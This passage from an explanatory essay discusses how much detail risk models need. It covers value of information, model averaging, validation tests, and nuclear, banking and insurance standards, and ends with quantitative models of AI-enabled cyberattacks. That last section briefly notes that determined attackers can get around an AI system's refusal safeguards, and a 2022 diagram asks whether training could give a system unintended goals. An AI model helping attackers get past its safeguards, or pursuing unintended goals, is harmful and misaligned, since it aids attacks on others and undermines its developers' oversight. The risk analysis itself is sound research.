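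*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies the same kind of calculation to global catastrophic risks, with asteroids and other near-Earth objects as the example. It measures the value of research by how much more cost-effective the research makes risk reduction, which avoids putting a price on lives. In the pump example, investigating first would give the owner 49% more risk reduction for the price of one measure, not counting the cost of the investigation.

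In an outbreak, officials may be unsure how a disease spreads and how well their measures will work. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, which studies the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, recommends assessing the two uncertainties together. Studying one at a time could waste effort on a question whose answer would not change the response.

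### When nobody can defend a probability

The 30% chance of a shared cause was an assumption, and the owner may have no good reason to prefer it to any other figure. Finding out whether there is a shared cause is worth nothing if the chance is 0% or 100%, because the owner already knows the answer. It is worth the most, 0.61 in 10,000, when the chance is about 39% and the two options tie. An investigation that costs more than that is not worthwhile whatever the chance.

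*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. Its worked example compares two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy under 12 combinations of assumptions that the evidence does not rule out. Learning the true values of all the inputs was worth £329 per patient under the usual assumptions, but between £84 and £514 across the 12 combinations. The preferred treatment also depended on which combination was used.

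As in the pump example, the highest value came from a mixture of assumptions under which the two treatments tied. The highest value for any one combination was £349, so an analyst who checked the 12 combinations separately would have missed the overall maximum. By this measure, perfect information would be worth buying under all the assumptions if it cost £50 per patient, and under none of them if it cost £800. If it cost £250, whether to buy it would depend on which assumptions the analyst chose.

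Climate researchers face the same problem with models that combine the economy and the climate. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across several such models without assigning them probabilities, and concludes that allowing for their differences favours faster emissions cuts. This method avoids made-up probabilities, but it can't protect a policy against a flaw that all the models share.

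### Averaging rival models

A more common approach is model averaging, in which the analyst builds several plausible models, weights each by how well it fits the data, and averages their predictions. The expected cuts of 0.96 and 0.74 in the pump example are averages of this kind, with weights of 70% and 30%.

Data can improve the weights. Suppose the owner finds records of 1,000 occasions when similar plants needed both pumps. If the two pumps never failed together, the chance of a shared cause falls from 30% to 21%, and the third pump is still the better choice. If they failed together once, the chance rises to 61%, and separating the pumps becomes the better choice.

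Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010), in *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, averaged ten models of an implanted device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. Using records of 965 patients, they weighted each model by the probability that it would best predict another set of similar data. They judged the models by prediction rather than truth because they believed the real process was far more complex than any of the ten.

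Their data covered an average of less than four years per patient, but the decision depended on costs and benefits over a lifetime. One model assumed that the risk of death stops rising at 70, and others let it follow various curves. All of these fitted the data reasonably well but diverged at the oldest ages, where there were few patients. The weights are therefore weak evidence about the part of the model that could matter most. Strong and colleagues warn of this problem in general, noting that data on a drug's effect after two years can't test everything that determines its effect after ten.

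Model averaging also covers only the models someone has built. Suppose one model treats pump failures as independent and the other assumes a shared cause that always disables every pump. The weights on the two models will add up to 100% even if the real shared cause usually leaves one pump working. An error term can cover that possibility without another model. But analysts can use a rival model to estimate how each policy would perform if that model were right, which they can't do with a vague error term.

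According to *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025), averaging across candidate causal structures helps a decision most when the analyst is seriously unsure which structure is right and the candidates lead to very different actions. If they all lead to much the same policy, the analyst can pick any of them. Candidates can differ in their level of detail. For example, *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling* considers whether to treat coronary artery disease as one condition or split it into high-risk and low-risk forms.

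Without outcome data, people have to assign the weights themselves. Researchers have asked experts to judge rival models of how nuclear waste repositories will behave, for instance in Zio and Apostolakis (1996), *Two methods for the structured assessment of model uncertainty by experts*, and Baraldi and Zio (2010), *A Comparison Between Probabilistic and Dempster‐Shafer Theory Approaches to Model Uncertainty Analysis*. Strong and colleagues doubt that people can give meaningful probabilities for whole models, which are abstractions that nobody can observe. They think it is easier to judge the error in an observable quantity, such as the share of patients still exercising after a year.

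### Errors that nobody imagined

The main objection to discrepancy analysis is that the error terms are also judgements. An analyst who has never thought of a flooded pump room may give the error term too narrow a range. The students and mechanics who saw the pruned fault trees showed how easily people overlook missing causes. The resulting interval would then falsely appear to allow for structural error.

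Strong and colleagues concede that defensible judgements about these errors are likely to be hard to make, and think the method is most useful for finding the parts of a model that need more thought. Strong's thesis adds that the judgements can be crude as long as they allow for large errors. If learning the error terms is worth little even then, the model is probably good enough. If it is worth a lot, the analyst should think harder about the errors or rebuild the model. *Overcoming structural uncertainty in computer models* (2014), a news release about the later paper, also recommends allowing for a wide range of errors.

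The pump example shows how large an error an analyst might have to allow for. With an error term of 5%, as in the exercise study, the detailed model's baseline of 5.9 in 10,000 would be 98 standard deviations from the coarse model's 1 in 10,000. Allowing for a tenfold error would cover this difference, but would be far too narrow with a third pump, because the coarse model then gives 0.01 in 10,000 and the detailed model 5.01 in 10,000, a factor of about 500.

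Splitting the calculation into smaller steps makes this error easier to notice. The analyst can ask an engineer how likely the third pump is to fail once the first two have failed. This probability is 1% in the coarse model and 85% in the detailed one. An engineer who has never imagined a flood might still think 1% is far too low, because two failed pumps suggest that something is wrong with the whole system. This supports the researchers' claim that people judge parts better than wholes, at least when the analyst chooses the parts well.

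A generous range also has to be wide, which a pessimistic one may not be. If the owner assumes a 90% chance of a shared cause to be on the safe side, learning the truth appears to be worth only 0.10 in 10,000, less than a quarter of its value at 30%. The owner would then separate the pumps without investigating, which would achieve nothing if there were no shared cause. The error terms must also differ between policies, because multiplying every option's risk by the same factor would correct only the baseline.

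Analysts can also put a limit on what the model leaves out. In *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and colleagues quantify the uncertainty that remains after analysts have listed their scenarios, and use it to set bounds on a probability about the repository's safety. In an invented example, the listed scenarios have a combined probability of 95%, and the chance of a serious leak if one of them occurs is 1%. The overall chance of a serious leak is then between 0.95%, if none of the missing scenarios causes one, and 5.95%, if all of them do. Better modelling of the listed scenarios could lower both figures by less than one percentage point. To narrow the range, the analysts would have to find the missing scenarios or show that their combined probability is below 5%, a figure that is itself a judgement.

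## Checks and professional standards for a model's level of detail

Estimating what a model leaves out takes judgement, but an analyst can first run checks that reveal particular omissions. Modellers have developed several, and nuclear, banking and insurance authorities have written some of them into their standards. Most of these checks can be run before a catastrophe happens.

### What validation can mean

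In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify, or prove true, a model of a natural system. A proof needs a closed system, in which the modeller knows everything that affects the result. The groundwater under a valley is an open system, because rain, rock and wells affect it in ways that nobody has fully measured. Several different models can fit the same measurements, and two errors in one model can cancel out. A correct prediction therefore supports a model without proving it. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) accepts the argument and summarizes it as meaning that complex models can only be invalidated.

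Modellers responded by replacing the term "validation" with "history matching", then "quality assurance" and finally "evaluation", partly because "validated" suggests that a model has permanently passed a single test. The National Research Council also cites limited evidence that in 20–30% of groundwater analyses, new data overturn the basic picture behind the model. Such data rarely arrive for most catastrophic risks, so a wrong picture can last much longer.

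The philosopher Wendy Parker asks the narrower question of whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. The warhead model from the treaty example is adequate for forecasting the risk as long as the mix of warheads stays the same, but inadequate for estimating the effect of a treaty that leaves the mix open. A single judgment about whether the model is valid can't distinguish between these uses.

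The two positions differ less than they seem to when the event has never happened. On the 1994 argument, no observation can confirm an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, though analysts can check parts of it, such as how often warning systems raise false alarms. On Parker's view, a government choosing between two treaties may not need that estimate, only evidence about which treaty lowers the risk more. But a claim that one treaty lowers the risk more is still about effects that nobody has seen. An analyst who states a model's purpose knows what evidence to look for, but that evidence may not exist.

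Weil, too, tied a model's adequacy to the decision it informs, and named senior decision makers as its most important judges, ahead of its builders and other modellers. Decision makers are well placed to say whether a model answers their question, but their confidence is poor evidence that the answer is right. Before 2008, for example, many investors trusted ratings of mortgage securities that turned out to be wrong. Weil also required a model's recommendations to be correct, and complained that modellers leave out obviously important factors because no data exist in the form they want.

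### Boundary, policy and extreme-condition tests

In 1980 Jay Forrester and Peter Senge published a set of tests for system dynamics, a method founded by Forrester that simulates feedback between quantities such as population and pollution. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, there were 17 tests in three groups, which covered a model's structure, its behaviour and its implications for policy. Each group includes a test of the model's boundary. Together, the boundary tests amount to this procedure:

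1. Name something outside the boundary and explain how it could affect the result.
2. Add it to the model, with rough but plausible numbers.
3. See whether the model's behaviour changes.
4. See whether the recommended policy changes.

Suppose a town can build a levee that halves the chance of flooding, or buy out the lowest-lying homes, which would prevent 30% of flood losses. The levee looks better if the model leaves out new building behind it. But people may build more behind a levee, and if the property there grows in value by 50%, the levee prevents only 25% of losses and the buyout becomes the better choice. In that case, the model's boundary was too narrow for this decision. If the property were likely to grow in value by only 10%, the levee would still prevent 45% of losses, and the town could leave the growth out when choosing between the two.

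Passing the test shows only that one proposed addition doesn't matter to one choice. The model may still lack important details that nobody proposed adding, and the rough numbers in step 2 may be wrong.

Another of Forrester and Senge's policy tests is whether a model correctly predicts how a system changed after an earlier policy. The town could use its model to predict how much people built behind a levee finished twenty years ago. This tests how people react to a levee, and it is one of the few tests of a policy effect that does not need a disaster. An accurate prediction is weaker evidence about the new levee if that levee is much higher than the old one or the town's planning rules have changed.

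In an extreme-condition test, the analyst sets an input to a value so extreme that the right answer is obvious. For example, when the simulated lockdown stopped all transmission, infections could only fall, so an analyst could have seen that the hybrid model's predicted rise was wrong without the detailed simulation. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can be right at both extremes and wrong in between.

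Yaman Barlas, a system dynamics researcher, argued in 1996 that the order in which a model is tested matters. He said analysts should first compare each equation with what they know about the real system, then run the model under extreme and altered conditions, and finally compare its output with history. A modeller who starts with history can adjust the parameters until the output fits, and may then stop looking for structural mistakes. The Phillips curve models, for example, would have fit the historical data well.

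System dynamics modelers disagreed about how much weight to give a model's fit to historical data. Sommer (1981), in *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*, describes how Forrester and his co-workers objected to using statistical tests for validation, and argues for keeping non-predictive tests as one step among several. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argues that no single test can establish a model's validity and that confidence has to come from many tests.

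People who invent good tests for models may still use a model too confidently, which is a reason to have outsiders run the tests. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model of the world's population, resources and pollution was as a policy tool.

### A benchmark for side effects

Boundary tests depend on someone naming what the model omits, and people often failed to do this in the fault tree experiments. A standard list of side effects might help. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) tests a method built on such a list, which includes gaming, costs shifted onto other people, and capture, where organised interests turn a policy to their own benefit.

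The benchmark has 96 real policy cases from eight fields, including energy, housing and finance. Each case has scores for the policy's direct benefit, its side effects and the government's capacity to carry it out, plus a target recommendation to implement, modify, pilot or block the policy. Shu's "side-effect simulator" uses the scores to predict side effects and choose a recommendation. It found 97.5% of the side effects, compared with 78.5% for a method based on feedback loops and 51% for ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

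The feedback method chose the target recommendation in 91 of the 96 cases, and the simulator did so in 84. The simulator still came first on the overall score, because finding side effects counts for 42% of it. On the remaining 58%, the feedback method did slightly better. The simulator also scored perfectly in a separate check of how well each method identified the most important types of side effect. But it named all seven types in every case, and only 42% of those were correct.

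This is very weak evidence about real policies. No outside experts coded any cases, and the only second check of the coding was internal and covered 32 cases. Shu did not compare the predictions with what the policies did, and acknowledges that the results don't show that a government would decide better with the simulator. The simulator also works from scores for the same kinds of side effect it is supposed to find, which gives it a large advantage over an analyst who starts without them. The list is still a reasonable prompt for the first step of a boundary test. The results also suggest that an analyst can notice more side effects without choosing better policies.

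### Refining one part at a time

An analyst can test whether a model is detailed enough for a choice by splitting one part of it into finer pieces, rerunning the model for every option and checking whether the ranking changes. A sensible place to start is the part whose error terms most influence the result. If several refinements in a row don't change the ranking, and each changes the estimated effects less than the one before, there is little reason to continue.

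A refinement test can also justify leaving detail out. The National Research Council found that modellers often make models more detailed than necessary. One government modeller told its committee that interested groups want their concerns represented even when those concerns don't affect the results. The test gives modellers grounds to refuse, but it should cover the policy those groups care about, because a detail that doesn't affect the total can still change the results for one policy option.

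Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, warn that starting with a simple model and adding processes one at a time may never produce an adequate model, because processes interact. In an invented example, a coastal town can either evacuate before a storm, which would save 80 lives, or build shelters, which would save 60. Two roads lead out of town, and either could carry everyone.

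| Detail added to the model | Lives saved by evacuation | Lives saved by shelters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 |
| The storm floods the north road | 80 | 60 |
| The storm brings trees down on the south road | 80 | 60 |
| Both | 0 | 60 |

Two details can change a model's conclusion together even if neither does so alone, so an analyst who tests each one separately would conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal the problem, but 20 possible details make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The analyst can narrow the search by asking what would have to go wrong for the leading policy to fail and testing the details involved together.

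### Comparing models built separately

Another check is to have two or more teams model the same question without seeing each other's work. They should compare the predicted effects of each policy as well as the baseline risk, because they can agree on one and disagree on the other. If the teams made different simplifications and still got similar effects, the result probably doesn't depend on those simplifications. Edmonds and Gershenson suggest using a combination of related models that each make different compromises.

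Agreement between teams can't be used to detect an omission they all share. For example, the three firms' first estimates for Hurricane Katrina covered only wind, and all were too low. A fourth team that also modelled only wind could have increased confidence in the estimates without making them more accurate.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement, since at least one of the models must be wrong. Planners could see from the two conflicting flood maps of Los Angeles, for example, that they could not rely on either map for a single neighbourhood without more evidence. The teams then have to find the cause of the disagreement. They can swap one component at a time, such as the drains or the terrain data, until the results converge.

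### What the US nuclear regulator expects

When an owner uses a risk assessment to support a request to change the terms of a reactor's licence, the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expect the assessment to be detailed enough to model the impact of that change. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets out this expectation. The owner has to trace cause and effect from the change to the parts of the model it would affect. If the model has no such parts, the owner should add them or evaluate the impact qualitatively. The guide is not a regulation, so owners can use other methods if they can justify them.

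This check resembles the consistency condition, in which the detail a model needs also depends on the interventions being considered. It is easier to apply because the model's owner doesn't need a perfect model for comparison. But tracing a path shows only that the model can respond to the change, and the response could still be wrong.

According to *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a plant owner whose model lacks detail can extend the model, narrow the proposed change so that it no longer involves the missing part, or show with a pessimistic calculation that the missing part would not affect the decision. Sometimes a component in the model can stand in for one that is missing. For example, reactor models usually leave out pipe failures, but an analyst can judge which pipes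 matter most for safety by using other components on the same section of pipe that the model includes.

Drouin and colleagues require the model to include the major dependencies between systems. They also write that a coarser model generally overestimates risk somewhat. This is plausible for the simplifications they describe, such as giving every accident in a group the characteristics of the worst one. But the two-pump model, which treated failures as independent, underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly six.

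Even a conservative estimate of risk can exaggerate a safeguard's benefit. Suppose fire contributes 2 units of risk at a plant, but a model that ignores the sprinklers estimates 10. New cables that halve the fire risk will appear to remove 5 units when they remove only 1. Drouin and colleagues warn that conservative assumptions can hide the real sources of risk, particularly in models of fires and external hazards.

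The NRC doesn't rely on the model alone to detect shared causes of failure. Even if the model includes some of them, the owner should also judge qualitatively whether the change could:

- introduce a new shared cause that the plant has no defence against
- make an existing shared cause more likely
- introduce a new link between components, such as a common location, that the plant has no defence against
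- weaken an existing defence

Suppose an owner wants to save space by moving two separated pumps into one room. On the earlier figures, the move would raise the chance that both fail from 3.45 to 5.90 in 10,000. A model that treats the failures as independent would show no increase, so the request would appear to satisfy the NRC's rule that any increase in risk must be small. Anyone who had thought about why the pumps were apart would notice the problem when answering the question about new links.

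These expectations may change. Patel (2026) reported in July, in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, that the agency has proposed 553 pages of new licensing rules. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is part of a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations under an executive order. The NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, said it removes rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism. Some conservatism is surely unnecessary, but safety margins are also the agency's main protection against causes nobody has modelled, so omissions in the models will matter more if the margins shrink.

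### Banks and hurricane insurers

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes good practice in general terms and has no direct counterpart to the nuclear rule about detail. Banks should examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its output with real outcomes, and have independent experts challenge it. Those experts need enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

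Two other parts of the Federal Reserve's guidance are more relevant to level of detail. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and advises banks to analyse the new use and its limitations first. It also tells banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data, methods or assumptions, because one mistake could affect them all. In principle, this would cover mortgage models that all assumed house prices could not fall everywhere at once.

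The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, which spares banks a lot of paperwork. But multiplying a few default rates together is also simple arithmetic, and it assumes that the defaults are independent. A bank could read the definition as exempting this calculation from review, even though review ought to catch a mistaken assumption of independence.

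The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC, which supervises national banks, said in its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that it planned to ask for information on banks' use of these systems. It has since produced a separate framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026).

Florida's rules for hurricane models are more specific about protective measures. A state commission, set up after Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, reviews the models that insurers use to justify their rates. Its standards cover measures such as stronger roof coverings, metal straps that tie the roof to the walls, and window shutters. Modellers must justify the reduction in damage they credit to each measure, both alone and in combination, and report the reductions for standard houses at several wind speeds.

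Combinations of measures matter because their effects overlap. When a window breaks, wind enters the house and pushes up on the roof, so shutters and roof straps partly prevent the same damage. If shutters alone would cut losses by 20% and straps alone by 30%, a model that added the two would predict a 50% cut, when the true figure might be 40%. Engineering standards for shutters also can't establish how many residents will close them before a storm, so a model could estimate the effect of closed shutters correctly and still overstate what a programme to subsidise shutters would achieve.

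### Whether the standards improve decisions

It is hard to find direct evidence that any of these standards lead to better decisions. The documents explain why the requirements are reasonable but don't compare decisions made with and without them. US reactors have become safer over the decades in which the NRC has used risk assessments, but equipment, training and maintenance also improved in that period.

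Improving a model does not always improve the decision based on it. Before 2008, for instance, adjustments made outside the models left credit ratings less accurate than the models' own results. Evaluation can also start too late. According to the National Research Council, the US Environmental Protection Agency and other organisations traditionally began evaluating a model only when they built or applied it, after they had chosen the question and the basic picture of the system. Mistakes in those early choices are hard to discover later and even harder to correct.

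Some of the standards would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give teams of engineers the same requests for plant changes, some with a hidden shared cause of failure, and ask only half the teams to answer the NRC's four questions. After a hurricane, insurers could compare claims from houses with and without shutters, and check the difference against the credit the model gives for shutters. They would have to allow for other differences between the houses, since people who buy shutters may also look after their roofs. The banking guidance would be harder to study, because banks on either side of the $30 billion line can choose whether to follow it.

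Until someone does such studies, the case for the standards rests mainly on the reasoning behind each check. That reasoning is strongest for the check that traces a policy to the parts of the model it would change, because a model without such parts cannot estimate the policy's effect.

### The checks applied to two pumps

Suppose the detailed model of the two reactor pumps is right, so 5% of each pump's failures disable both pumps. The owner knows only the coarse model and runs the checks in Barlas's order.

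The owner first checks the equation against what is known about the plant. The model multiplies the two failure rates, which is correct only if the pumps fail independently. The owner asks an engineer how often the second pump would fail once the first has failed. The model implies 1%, and the true figure is 5.9%. The engineer might notice that 1% is too low, but both numbers sound small, and someone who has never seen two pumps fail together could easily accept it.

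The next test is to try extreme conditions. The model correctly predicts no risk if the pumps never fail and certain failure if they always do. The owner tries ten pumps instead of two, and the model predicts that all ten will fail together once in 100 billion billion demands. Someone who had tested them every second since the Big Bang would probably never have seen it happen. No set of machines in one building is that reliable, so the model must be missing something, though the test doesn't show what. If the model included the shared cause, it would predict that all ten fail about once in 2,000 demands.

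The owner then traces each policy to the part of the model it would change. Buying a third pump passes because it raises the number of pumps from two to three. Separating the pumps changes nothing, because the model has no rooms and no link between the failures. This check exposes the missing shared cause because the owner has to ask why anyone would separate the pumps, and the answer is that something could disable both. Under the NRC's guidance, the owner would now have to add the link or assess it qualitatively. An owner who only ran the model would take the missing link as proof that separation is useless. The check would also have missed the problem if a third pump had been the only proposal.

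Adding detail to the model shows how much the omission matters. As before, adding the 5% link puts separation ahead of the third pump, and allowing for shared causes that leave one pump working reverses the order again. Because the ranking is still changing, the owner should look for the number that decides it. If 5% of failures disable both existing pumps, the third pump is the better choice unless the same causes would also disable it more than about two thirds of the time. In the US records, a cause that disables two pumps also disables a third pump in roughly a quarter of cases. The share might be well above two thirds for pumps in a room that floods, and an engineer can inspect the room to assess that risk.

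A second team's model would help only if that team did not also multiply the failure rates. If it did, both models would give 1 in 10,000. The plant's own history would hardly help, because the owner will almost certainly never see both pumps fail together, whether or not they share a cause of failure. If the plant needs its backup cooling four times in its remaining life, the chance that both pumps ever fail together is about 0.24% with the shared cause and 0.04% without it.

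## Models of catastrophic risk from AI

The US nuclear regulator can ask for a risk model detailed enough to show the effect of a change because engineers have spent fifty years working out how to build one. AI regulators have begun asking for risk models before there is an agreed method for building them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to modelling the "systemic" risks of their most advanced systems, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define "state of the art" and that experts don't agree on what it means.

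Developers' safety policies have mostly set thresholds for what an AI system can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) found that these thresholds relied on words such as "meaningful" and "significant" and lacked probabilities. The developer Magic was more precise and included a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs among its criteria. But even a precise threshold of this kind measures only ability, so a developer whose system crosses it still doesn't know how much harm an added safeguard prevents.

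In 2022 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) published a large diagram of questions on which the risk from AI might depend, such as how suddenly AI will improve and whether training can produce a system with unintended goals. The researchers hoped to add experts' probabilities later, but they published mainly the structure, with arrows showing which questions bear on which others. Two people who disagree about a safeguard can use such a diagram to find the underlying question they disagree on, but without probabilities they can't calculate how much the safeguard would lower the risk.

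### Multiplying the steps of a cyberattack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, offer a way to calculate it. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, and keep the most plausible and important ones.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success.
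3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Pair each quantity with a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems.
5. Ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, combine them, and repeat many times to get a range for the total.

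In its simplest form, the calculation is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ) × damage per success

where each *p* is the chance that one step succeeds if the earlier ones have. Here is an invented example with two steps:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
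| Chance of then locking the files | 25% | 30% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| **Expected yearly damage** | **$100 million** | **$405 million** |

The damage quadruples even though no single quantity rises by more than half. Because the model multiplies the five quantities, halving any one of them halves the damage. The model therefore ranks safeguards only by how much someone thinks each would reduce the quantity it targets.

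In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. For a scenario in which criminals hold smaller companies' data to ransom, nine cybersecurity experts each had to make 50 estimates. Because this process was so slow, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

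In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher when attackers had the best AI available in October 2025 than when they had none. It was generally higher still when the AI could solve every task in the benchmarks. AI systems have improved so much since October 2025 that the estimates for AI that solves every task are probably now more relevant.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to *reduce* the damage. The simulated experts thought it might mislead skilled attackers, but the fall also came from how they stated their uncertainty. Suppose that, without AI, a ransom is most likely to be $10 million but could be anywhere from $5 million to $100 million. The method calculates an average as

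(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

which gives about $24 million. Now suppose a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely ransom to $12 million, but gives a range of only $8 million to $20 million. The average falls to about $13 million. By being too sure of the range, the expert has turned an increase in risk into a decrease. The same mistake could make a useless safeguard look effective, if analysts used a wide range for the risk without it and a narrow one for the risk with it.

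The human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransom scenario for smaller companies. Their probability estimates differed by an average of just 6%. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and think the models are more useful for setting priorities.

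### What the cyber models can't say about safeguards

The nine models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of a developer's safeguards, such as training the system to refuse harmful requests. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could get around them, and they suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker does.

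That factor should apply only to the damage that AI adds. In the example above, AI adds $305 million to a baseline of $100 million. If one attacker in five gets past the safeguards, the expected damage is $100 million + 0.2 × $305 million = $161 million. Multiplying the whole $405 million by 0.2 would give $81 million, which is less than the damage without any AI.

A single factor is also too coarse if attackers differ. Suppose the 20% who get through are the most skilled and would have caused 70% of the added damage. The safeguards then prevent only 30% of it, and the damage is about $314 million. A developer who knew only that the safeguards stop 80% of attackers would greatly overestimate their effect.

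Leaving out other routes also exaggerates the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, as it did for the AI shutdown rule. If phishing works 30% of the time and a software flaw works 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Blocking phishing lowers this to 20%, a reduction of 55%. Analysts can add a "leak" term for routes they haven't listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If unlisted routes also work 20% of the time, blocking phishing lowers the chance of getting in from 55% to 36%, a reduction of only 35%.

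Other omissions make safeguards look less effective than they are. For example, the models don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although fewer people should attempt an attack that is less likely to work. If a safeguard halves the success rate and 30% of attackers give up as a result, successful attacks fall by 65%, but the models would give a reduction of only 50%.

Adding detail would help with some of these problems, but Murray and colleagues give a reason to limit it besides the shortage of data. An expert estimating how often a state's hackers get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such attempts succeed, including by routes nobody has listed. Splitting the question requires the analyst to list routes, and some will be missing. Experts may also picture a different attack for each part, so that the combined estimates describe no attack that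 could happen. The researchers therefore avoid splitting a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

This is a good rule for estimating the total risk, but a model with a single number for "getting in" would fail the NRC's tracing check when a safeguard blocks only one route.

### A network that includes the defences

The Berkeley paper by Jackson and colleagues starts from a threshold that a regulator might care about, such as AI helping attackers outpace cyber defences. The analyst breaks the threshold into variables and joins them in a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram used earlier to link a storm to two levees. One variable might be the growth in phishing caused by AI. It could have four levels, depending on which AI tools are available and how well filters detect phishing. The network also includes defences, so a user can adjust them and see how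 the chance of crossing the threshold changes.

The two methods overlap, since Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks to combine their estimates. The main difference is that the scenario models cover particular attacks in detail but leave out how defenders respond to AI, while the Berkeley network covers attack and defence together in less detail.

Including a defence isn't enough to estimate its effect, because users can ask the network the wrong question. Suppose half of all companies are heavily targeted by attackers, and 80% of those buy a strong email filter, compared with 20% of the rest. The yearly chance of a break-in is:

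| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted company | 20% | 40% |
| Other company | 2% | 4% |

The filter halves every company's risk of a break-in. But a user who enters "has the filter" as an observation will get a risk of 16.4%, and one who enters "no filter" will get 11.2%, because companies with the filter are mostly the heavily targeted ones. To estimate the effect of requiring filters, the user has to cut the arrow from targeting to buying a filter, as with the demolished levee. The risk is then 11% if every company has the filter and 22% if none does.

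A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, such as better filters leading attackers to write better messages, which lead companies to buy better filters. Analysts can represent this loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each year, so that this year's attacks affect next year's filters. The copies require more probabilities, and networks already need many. A four-level variable that depends on five other four-level variables has a table with 4⁵ = 1,024 rows.

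Experiments can supply some of the numbers. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which 54% of recipients clicked on automated, personalised phishing messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In a 2022 model of AI's effect on cyberattacks, AI matched human experts only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. If a network's figure for AI's persuasiveness were too low, the network would understate the benefit of measures against phishing.

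The Berkeley paper claims that using a range of probabilities for each variable prevents the overconfidence of single estimates. But these ranges don't account for errors in the network's structure, and the researchers warn that a network's structure and numbers both need regular review.

### What 22 experts thought

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its conclusions combine expert opinion with the organisers' own analysis, and most of them are untested.

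The participants thought that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. Lower bounds are not enough to estimate a policy's effect. If the risk is at least 5% without a rule and at least 2% with it, the rule might reduce the risk by three percentage points, by ten, or not at all.

Most current models also treat their parameters as independent, but AI abilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. The cyber study accounts for part of this by tying its estimates to benchmark scores, so they rise together for a capable system. Modelling every link explicitly would add many more uncertain inputs. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten form 45.

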